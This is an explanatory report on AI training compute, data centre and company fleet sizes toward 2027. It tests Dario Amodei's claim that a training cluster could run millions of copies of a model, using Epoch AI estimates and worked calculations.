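# Training compute and AI cluster sizes toward 2027, and how many copies of a model they could run

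## What is the claim about clusters and copies?

Training a large AI model keeps a great many specialised chips busy for months. Running the trained model takes only a small part of that hardware for any one task, and much the same chips do both jobs. A company that has just finished training a model therefore has enough hardware to run many copies of it at once, each doing its own work. Forecasts of economic growth and of the pace of AI research depend partly on how many copies could run and how much human work they would equal.

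In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it", adding in parentheses that "this matches projected cluster sizes by ~2027". The claim is one item in a list defining "powerful AI", near the start of an essay mostly about what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government. Amodei summarizes the definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee would, and able to work alone for hours, days or weeks. Its instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had published a similar estimate in 2022, and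 the AI 2027 scenario added detailed forecasts in 2025.

Amodei gives no calculation for "millions", and in the next item he refers to "these million copies", so the figure is probably best read as an order of magnitude.

He also says each instance would work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and he does give a basis for this figure: AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, about 60 times as long, and someone who drafts a page in half an hour takes 90 times as long. The range is fair for reading and writing, but that doesn't mean a whole job would go 10 to 100 times faster, since much of a job is waiting for something else. Amodei concedes in the same item that the physical world or other software may slow an instance down. He expected the speed to stay roughly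 the same, because larger models run more slowly and better chips run them faster, and the two effects had about cancelled out so far.

The essay lists more such limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, however intelligent the predictor. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow progress, and physics sets some absolute limits. Amodei guesses that these factors hold intelligence back heavily at first, and that it finds ways around some of them over time.

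### The figure of 50 million

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of the same technology. He added a thought experiment in which a national security adviser has to respond to a literal country of geniuses that appears in about 2027. "Imagine, say, 50 million people", Amodei writes, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

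Amodei's "say" marks the 50 million as an illustrative number. He does not derive it from any number of chips, and nothing suggests that he meant it as an update of "millions". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) soon covered the essay for Fortune in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*. According to the headline, every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, but Amodei's passage describes one imaginary country and gives no figure for a cluster.

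The speeds in the thought experiment are also imprecise. AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" in one clause, but the country has a ten-to-one speed advantage in the next. Taken literally, 50 million people working ten times as fast would do the work of 500 million. An estimate has to separate the number of copies from the speed of each, or it will count the speed twice or leave it out.

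The date also involves two separate forecasts. In the 2024 essay, "~2027" refers to the size of clusters. A model that deserves the word "genius" could arrive before or after clusters of that size, and Amodei has hedged throughout about when it will. In January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. The next month, as Fortune (2026) reported, he explained why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of computing capacity to start in mid-2027. He said the industry could not produce that much, and that the buyer would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considered powerful AI likely if models kept improving with computing power, as the scaling laws describe, for another year or two. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster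 since about the summer, and argued for slowing it down.

### Four links

The claim about hardware depends on four statements, and each of them could fail while the others hold:

1. By about 2027, the clusters that train leading models reach a certain very large size.
2. The chips in such a cluster can also run the finished model.
3. The cluster's capacity, divided by what one copy uses, gives a number in the millions.
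4. That many copies amount to labour on a new scale.

Because the argument multiplies and divides its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If clusters turn out ten times larger than Amodei expected in 2024, but each copy also needs ten times as much hardware, the number of copies stays the same. If a copy does a tenth as much work in a day as a person, a million copies do the work of 100,000 people.

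The least controversial part of the claim is that the same chips can both train and run AI models. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on relations with China compiled for Congress, defines the graphics processing unit, the most common AI chip, as a chip for training and running AI models. It lists the same two uses for Google's tensor processing unit. The other three statements depend on numbers, which are easier to follow once some terms are defined.

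### Training, inference and the units of compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. It processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In the USCC's example, "unbelievable" may be split into "un", "believe" and "able". During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Later stages of training include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Training the largest models typically takes several months of continuous operation, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

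Inference means running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model takes in some text, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and the number of these active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, uses the standard rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

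A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a cluster's capacity is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s.

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines one H100e as a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact, low-precision format. Nvidia's newer GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. No chip reaches its peak in practice. The share of the peak used for useful work is called utilization, which *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts at 40% to 70% for frontier training.

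Take a cluster of 100,000 H100e that trains a model for 100 days at 40% utilization:

1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 100,000 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An H100 does half as much with 16-bit numbers, which training often uses. Another 100 days on the same chips would double the training compute without changing the size of the cluster, so you can't tell from training compute alone how many chips are available afterwards to run copies.

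Companies often announce their plans in gigawatts, which measure the electricity a site can draw. How many H100e a gigawatt represents depends on the chip and on what the figure includes. By Epoch AI's power figures, which include each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, a gigawatt supplies about 690,000 H100 chips, or enough GB200s to make 1.2 million H100e. Those numbers assume IT power, which covers the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overhead bring a facility's total to 20–50% more. An announced gigawatt could therefore mean anything from about 460,000 H100e, if it is total power for older chips, to 1.2 million, if it is IT power for GB200s. Actual consumption is lower, typically averaging 60–80% of capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's best estimate is that this was 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range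 from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and much of the width comes from uncertainties like these.

None of these units measures how much memory a chip has or how fast the chip can read it. Epoch AI notes that memory speed typically limits how fast a model can generate new tokens when it works on long texts.

### Clusters and fleets, replicas and copies

A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one training run, usually at one site. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts of IT power, with computing power equivalent to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the project will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

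A fleet is all the chips one company owns or rents, at every site and for every purpose, and it can be much larger than a cluster. At the end of 2025 the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held around 470,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's whole fleet at over a million, spread across chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Amodei's sentence refers to the resources used to train the model, which suggests he means the cluster. A count based on the fleet would start from a higher number, but would include chips already in use for customers and for the next model.

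One replica of a model, meaning a full set of its parameters loaded onto chips, can run many copies at once. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. Together they fill 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the company spreads them over 16 chips. If 100 software agents then use the model for separate tasks, such as fixing a bug or reading contracts, the chips read the parameters at each step and use them to produce the next token for all 100 agents together. Each agent counts as a copy, so the one replica is running 100 copies. The number of copies a replica serves in the same step is called the batch size, which here is 100.

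The agents share the parameters, but each needs its own memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the agent can continue without rereading its whole text. The 16 chips have 280 gigabytes left over, or 2.8 gigabytes per agent. The cache grows with the text, so agents working with long documents would soon fill that space, and the replica would have to serve fewer agents. Amodei's word "instance" could mean either a replica or a copy. His instances act independently on separate tasks, so they are copies, and counting replicas instead would give a number 100 times too low in this example.

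### Why another copy is cheap

Once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy without further training. The copy needs only time on the hardware. An employer who wants a second engineer as good as the first has to find or train one. Either way, that person needs some two decades of upbringing and schooling, and has to work to learn what the first engineer knows. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as an ongoing marginal cost. It estimates that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

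Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, the 16 chips in the hypothetical replica would cost about $31 an hour, or 31 cents an hour for each of its 100 agents. The figure depends on the batch size and the price of chips. It excludes the cost of training, which has already been spent by the time anyone decides whether to run another copy.

Another difference is how fast supply can grow. Epoch AI points out that a country cannot double its population in a year, but the stock of AI chips can double in that time, and at some companies it recently has. If software could do everything a worker does, the workforce could grow as fast as the chips. Current systems cannot, and Epoch AI warns against reading its estimates of "digital workers" as the number of jobs AI could take over. A human-equivalent worker therefore means the amount of AI output that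 replaces one person's working day, counting only the tasks the AI can do.

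## How much compute do training runs use, and how fast has it grown?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The largest training run in Epoch's data is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch's mid-2026 summary page puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4. xAI's previous model, Grok 3, was the first in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

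AI companies rarely publish such figures, so analysts reconstruct them. The easiest case is a model whose size and training text are public, since training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which makes 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-4, analysts have to start from the hardware. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a utilization of one third gives Epoch's figure:

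25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.2 million seconds × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For some models Epoch AI has neither kind of information and estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the result was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the error can be larger. The method gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of February 2025. But Epoch guessed in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million, which points to several times as much compute.

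### The models of late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. In its Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford HAI calls the entire industry systemically opaque about training compute. Outsiders therefore have to guess how much compute a model used. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, for instance, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used perhaps 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is no more than Grok 4 used.

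For a model of late 2026, the most specific information concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained it on 100,000 chips at its Abilene site, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). The Argentine news site also puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days, without giving a source. If the chips were GB200s, at 2.5 H100e each, and ran at 40% utilization, the compute was roughly:

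100,000 × 2.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 7.8 to 10.4 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That estimate assumes 8-bit numbers throughout. With 16-bit numbers the total halves, so a fair range is 0.8 to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about two to four times Grok 4's training compute. The calculation is rough and could miss later training on other machines.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next model to need 400,000 chips, though he gave no date and his company sells the chips. Infobae notes that such a run could take up the whole Abilene complex. That fits Epoch's estimate for the site, which is almost exactly the million H100e that 400,000 GB200s provide. Astra's training therefore needed about a quarter of Abilene's capacity.

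### What the growth consists of

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI fits this trend to models that were among the five largest when they were released. The November update of its *Trends in AI* (2026) still reports fivefold growth, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, and a total increase of about 10,000 times over the whole period. Training costs have risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

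Hardly any estimates exist for 2026, so the trend is weak evidence about that year. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, somewhat above the range for Astra. Another company may have done a larger run without disclosing it.

Training compute grows when companies use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI has estimated each factor for the period since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times:

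1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65

The direct estimate of growth over the same years is 4.17 times. The product is lower because Epoch lacks some of the data for many models, and a fit restricted to models with all three figures gives 4.27. Neither number needs to match the fivefold rate, which starts in 2020. Chips may also have spent more of their time on useful work, but Epoch left that factor out because it has utilization figures for only 22 models.

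Only two of these factors, more chips and faster chips, leave a company with more computing power when training ends. Together they give growth of about 2.4 times a year. Over three years, the rates above multiply training compute by about 48, but they multiply the computing power of the hardware used for a run by only 13 or 14. Projecting the number of copies from the fivefold trend will therefore overstate it.

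GPT-6 Astra may be an exception to the trend towards longer runs. If the duration Infobae reported is right, the run took about as long as GPT-4's did more than three years earlier, and nearly all of the increase in compute came from hardware. OpenAI used four times as many chips, each at least eight times as fast.

Runs can't keep getting longer in any case. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts earlier it has more time to compute, but it commits itself to older chips and older methods. By Epoch AI's estimates, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. A run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), where *g* is the combined rate of progress. The best length is 1/*g*:

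*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so 1/*g* ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This agrees with Epoch's median, which has a confidence interval of 6 to 14 months. If training runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, frontier runs would reach that length in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch estimates that longer runs have multiplied training compute by 1.4 a year since 2020. Without that contribution, growth would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 unless companies added chips faster.

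### The runs that AI 2027 projected

The AI 2027 scenario assumes faster growth than the public record shows. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects the training compute for a series of models by a fictional leading company. The first, Agent-0, uses 10²⁷ FLOP and finishes training in May 2025. Agent-1 uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and finishes in February 2026, and Agent-2 uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and finishes in March 2027.

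Dean's estimate for Agent-1 assumes a world stock of 18 million H100e, with the leading company using 9% of it and devoting 40% of that share to training. The resulting 650,000 or so H100e would perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP over eight months at 16-bit speed and 30% utilization. This total includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which Dean expects to take half of all training compute in 2025 and more after that.

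| Model | Finished or released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate |
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ | Dean's projection |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate |
| Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | Dean's projection |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | 0.8 to 2 × 10²⁷ | calculation from reported chips and days |
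| Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | Dean's projection |

Grok 4's training compute came within a factor of two of Agent-0's, but the gap has since widened. Astra came at least seven months after Agent-1's date and used between a fifth and a half of Agent-1's compute. At fivefold growth per year, that puts it a year to a year and a half behind. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the companies publish so little.

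If actual runs fell behind the forecast, it's because companies put a smaller share of their chips into any one model than Dean assumed, not because they had too few chips. Dean's assumptions give the leading company about 1.6 million H100e in the months around the end of 2025, which is close to Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI at that time.

Agent-2's training compute looks harder to match. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. Double Fairwater's rate is about 10²⁷ FLOP a month, at which a run of Agent-2's size would take 20 months. Even if Colossus 2 were somewhat faster than that, a company could hardly finish the run at one site by March 2027.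 Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to have capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut Agent-2's training time to a little over four months.

### Are giant training runs worth the money?

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mostly by scaling up pretraining, the text-prediction stage. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic, which he called a big disaster from the company's point of view. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

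Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a cheaper way of improving models. Until the autumn of 2024, companies typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all the later stages. Then new reinforcement learning methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a company cut pretraining compute about tenfold with no loss in performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them.

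OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks than it had time to prepare. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers were waiting for a GPT-5.

Chips were also scarce. Transformer reports You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed about half of them for three months to pretrain a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

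These explanations suggest a pause in the growth of training compute. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs an extra $4 million, but tripling a $200 million one costs an extra $400 million. At one estimated growth rate, tenfold every four months, a company would go from the smaller budget to the larger in eight months. Epoch therefore expected post-training to lose its price advantage within about a year, and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. You thought a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to wait until 2027. The figures for Astra support Epoch's expectation, but they don't show whether You was right, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the compute went into pretraining.

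Glenn Lockwood, who helped run a very large training job at Microsoft before moving to the data-storage company VAST, thinks the change is permanent. His May talk, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood 2026), argues that the industry learned an expensive lesson from the model meant to succeed GPT-4. He doesn't name the model, but his dates fit GPT-4.5. It cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. Assuming similar profit margins, Lockwood infers that one replica needed about 120 chips, compared with eight for the mainstream model. He believes OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was a success, was trained on a smaller and older machine.

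Lockwood also says that the chips in such a run come straight off the production line and fail in new ways, so specialists have to watch them around the clock for months. A run can go wrong after weeks and leave a useless model. He argues that companies would rather use a large cluster to finish sooner. If training takes a month on 10,000 chips, it takes three days on 100,000, at about the same cost. Most of the couple of dozen production runs he had data on seemed to be for moderately sized models that trained for hours or days. He thinks companies are still building enormous sites mostly because of sunk costs, since Microsoft bought the land for its Wisconsin site in 2023, when GPT-4 had just made scale look like the answer.

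Lockwood says the talk is part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. He doesn't identify the companies behind his two dozen runs, which may not include the leading developers. Astra reportedly trained for three or four months on 100,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, the kind of long run he thought companies were giving up. But that run used no more chips than the cluster of about 100,000 H100s that Dean believes OpenAI had in 2024, and it left most of Abilene free. Grok 4 also partly supports the sceptics. It had more pretraining than any other model of its time, yet Transformer notes that reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

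Further growth in training compute seems more likely than not, if only because the hardware is arriving anyway. Epoch AI expects the trends in compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. But even if Lockwood is right, the effect on the number of copies would be mild, because a company that trains a smaller model on part of its hardware still owns the rest, and a smaller model takes less compute to run.

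### One run across many sites

A company can link several sites for a training run too large for any one of them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 among the models already trained across more than one cluster. The usual method is data parallelism, in which every site holds the whole model and processes a different portion of the training text. After each step, the sites exchange and combine the parameter adjustments they have calculated, so they all start the next step from the same updated model.

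Splitting a training run across sites could slow it down if the sites spend their time waiting for one another. To test this, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre connects them. Together the sites hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

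The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each training step can process about 1.1 billion tokens before returns diminish sharply, so the run needs 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch allows a quarter of a second per step for exchanging data between sites, so that the exchange lengthens the run by at most 5%.

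Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending 72 trillion adjustments, at 16 bits each, over a 6-petabit-per-second link takes about 190 milliseconds more, so the whole exchange fits within the limit. The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch estimates that the entire network would cost $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

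Epoch deliberately chose pretraining, a difficult case because the sites must exchange data after every step. Much of reinforcement learning is easier to divide between distant sites because copies of the model attempt tasks separately.

Linked sites have other drawbacks. Every connection can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and the fibre needs permits from each state it crosses. A future training method might also require more communication than the network can carry. For these reasons Epoch expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt where they can find the power, and to prefer linked sites for runs above 10 gigawatts. The chips training one model would then be spread over many sites, and the "cluster" in Amodei's claim could be a large part of a company's fleet.

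## How large will data centres and company fleets be by the end of 2027?

The largest AI data centre has only just passed one gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart updated on 6 November, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, first with about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site is third with 824. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

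A more recent ranking by Epoch AI has Colossus 2 in the lead:

| Site | Users | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

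New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity because it runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's recent chips. Abilene has over 50% more H100e per megawatt.

Epoch AI bases most of these numbers on satellite images. It usually identifies the cooling equipment, works out how much heat that equipment can remove, and infers the power of the hardware. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could easily have 750 megawatts or 1,450, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

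Several sites are due to become much larger. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts, New Carlisle 1,925, OpenAI's site in New Mexico 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. Epoch AI expects all four to be complete in 2028. Of the five largest projects, only Colossus 2, at 1,531 megawatts, has a completion date in 2027.

### Slipping dates and a pause in the record

Those dates may well slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. The forecast dates were January 2026 for New Carlisle, February for Colossus 2, March for Microsoft's Atlanta site, May for Prometheus and July for Abilene. By Epoch's later estimates, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt around March, Colossus 2 around July and Abilene by November. If total power is still about 1.3 times IT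 power, as Epoch assumed in November 2025, Prometheus and Atlanta remain below a gigawatt.

Forecasts of size have been more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and it now has slightly more than that.

The Wisconsin site has slipped further than the others. A year ago Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish it by September 2027, but the expected completion date is now the second quarter of 2028. In Epoch's mid-2026 data, the site has the equivalent of about 890,000 H100s from February 2027, with no further increase until April 2028. That is probably enough for about a quarter of the 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month that Lee expected there by the end of 2027.

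The record for computing power at a single site rose from about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to about 760,000 in late May 2026. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held it at some point. Epoch AI calculates that the record doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. This rate is based on ten data points, all of them estimates. When Epoch varied them at random within their likely errors, it got growth rates between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

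In June 2026 Epoch AI expected this growth to pause. It found no site that would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Three sites could then overtake it: Google's Goodnight site with 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, the QTS site in Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November, and Hyperion with 3.7 million on 1 January 2028. Epoch calls this a return to the trend, although doubling every seven months from 2024 would give about 5 million by that date.

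A delay of a few months would therefore greatly change the size of the largest site at the end of 2027. If Cedar Rapids opens on time, the largest site will have about 3.5 million H100e. If it is delayed by as much as Colossus 2's first gigawatt was, the largest will be Goodnight, with 2.0 million, or a completed Colossus 2, with about 1.8 million, if Goodnight is late too. Epoch expected the first part of Cedar Rapids, with almost a million H100e, to open in mid-November 2026, and does not yet list the site among the five largest.

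The largest site also may not be the largest cluster, because companies can divide a site between several users and jobs, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2. In November 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training runs and estimated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. GPT-6 Astra used about a tenth of that, if its 100,000 chips were GB200s. A run on 2.5 million H100e in late 2027 would need about 70% of either Cedar Rapids or Hyperion, or several smaller sites linked together.

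### Company fleets at the end of 2025

The sites that Epoch AI tracks held about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The rest was in smaller or older data centres, or in ones Epoch had not found, so adding up known sites would badly underestimate a company's fleet.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Power tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

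For the other developers, Epoch has to combine leaked figures, company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own data on sites. It runs a simulation that draws each uncertain input from a range many times over, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results:

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
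|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, but about half of that served its cloud business and some of the rest ran services such as recommendation systems. The interval for DeepMind is wide because nobody outside Google knows exactly how the company divides its chips between DeepMind and these other uses. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-documented sites in Memphis.

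OpenAI's figure probably leaves out some chips that run its models, because Microsoft also sells access to those models through its own cloud, on hardware that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this hardware would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. The addition for Anthropic would also be roughly 25%. These chips belong in an estimate of how many copies of a model are running worldwide, but not in an estimate of how many the developer could put to work on its own projects.

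The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks about 16 million of those were already running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. The leading developers therefore used less than 40% of the running total, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%.

OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than world supply, by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, which increased its fleet without adding to the world's stock. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total. Their share then takes two and a half years to double, so they would still have room to outgrow world supply at the end of 2027.

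### What OpenAI told its investors

Both companies have been growing quickly in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing during the year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Because chips are also improving, that would mean about four times as many H100e as at the end of 2025, or roughly 7 million for OpenAI.

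The best-known figures for 2027 come from a memo OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026, which Bloomberg obtained. Mint reported that OpenAI expected its capacity to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would have 7 to 8 in 2027. It argued that its lead would be large and still growing even if Anthropic reached 8.

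OpenAI had an interest in giving a high forecast for itself and a low one for Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Quartz (2026) noted, and the memo was meant to persuade investors that OpenAI had a lead in computing. The wording is also vague, since "low double-digit" could mean 10 gigawatts or 14 and could refer to any month of 2027.

OpenAI's forecast that Anthropic will have 7 or 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027 is hard to reconcile with outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts a year earlier. Together they imply growth of only about 40%, though Anthropic's spending on computing has been almost quadrupling. Either the outside forecasts are too high or OpenAI's is too low.

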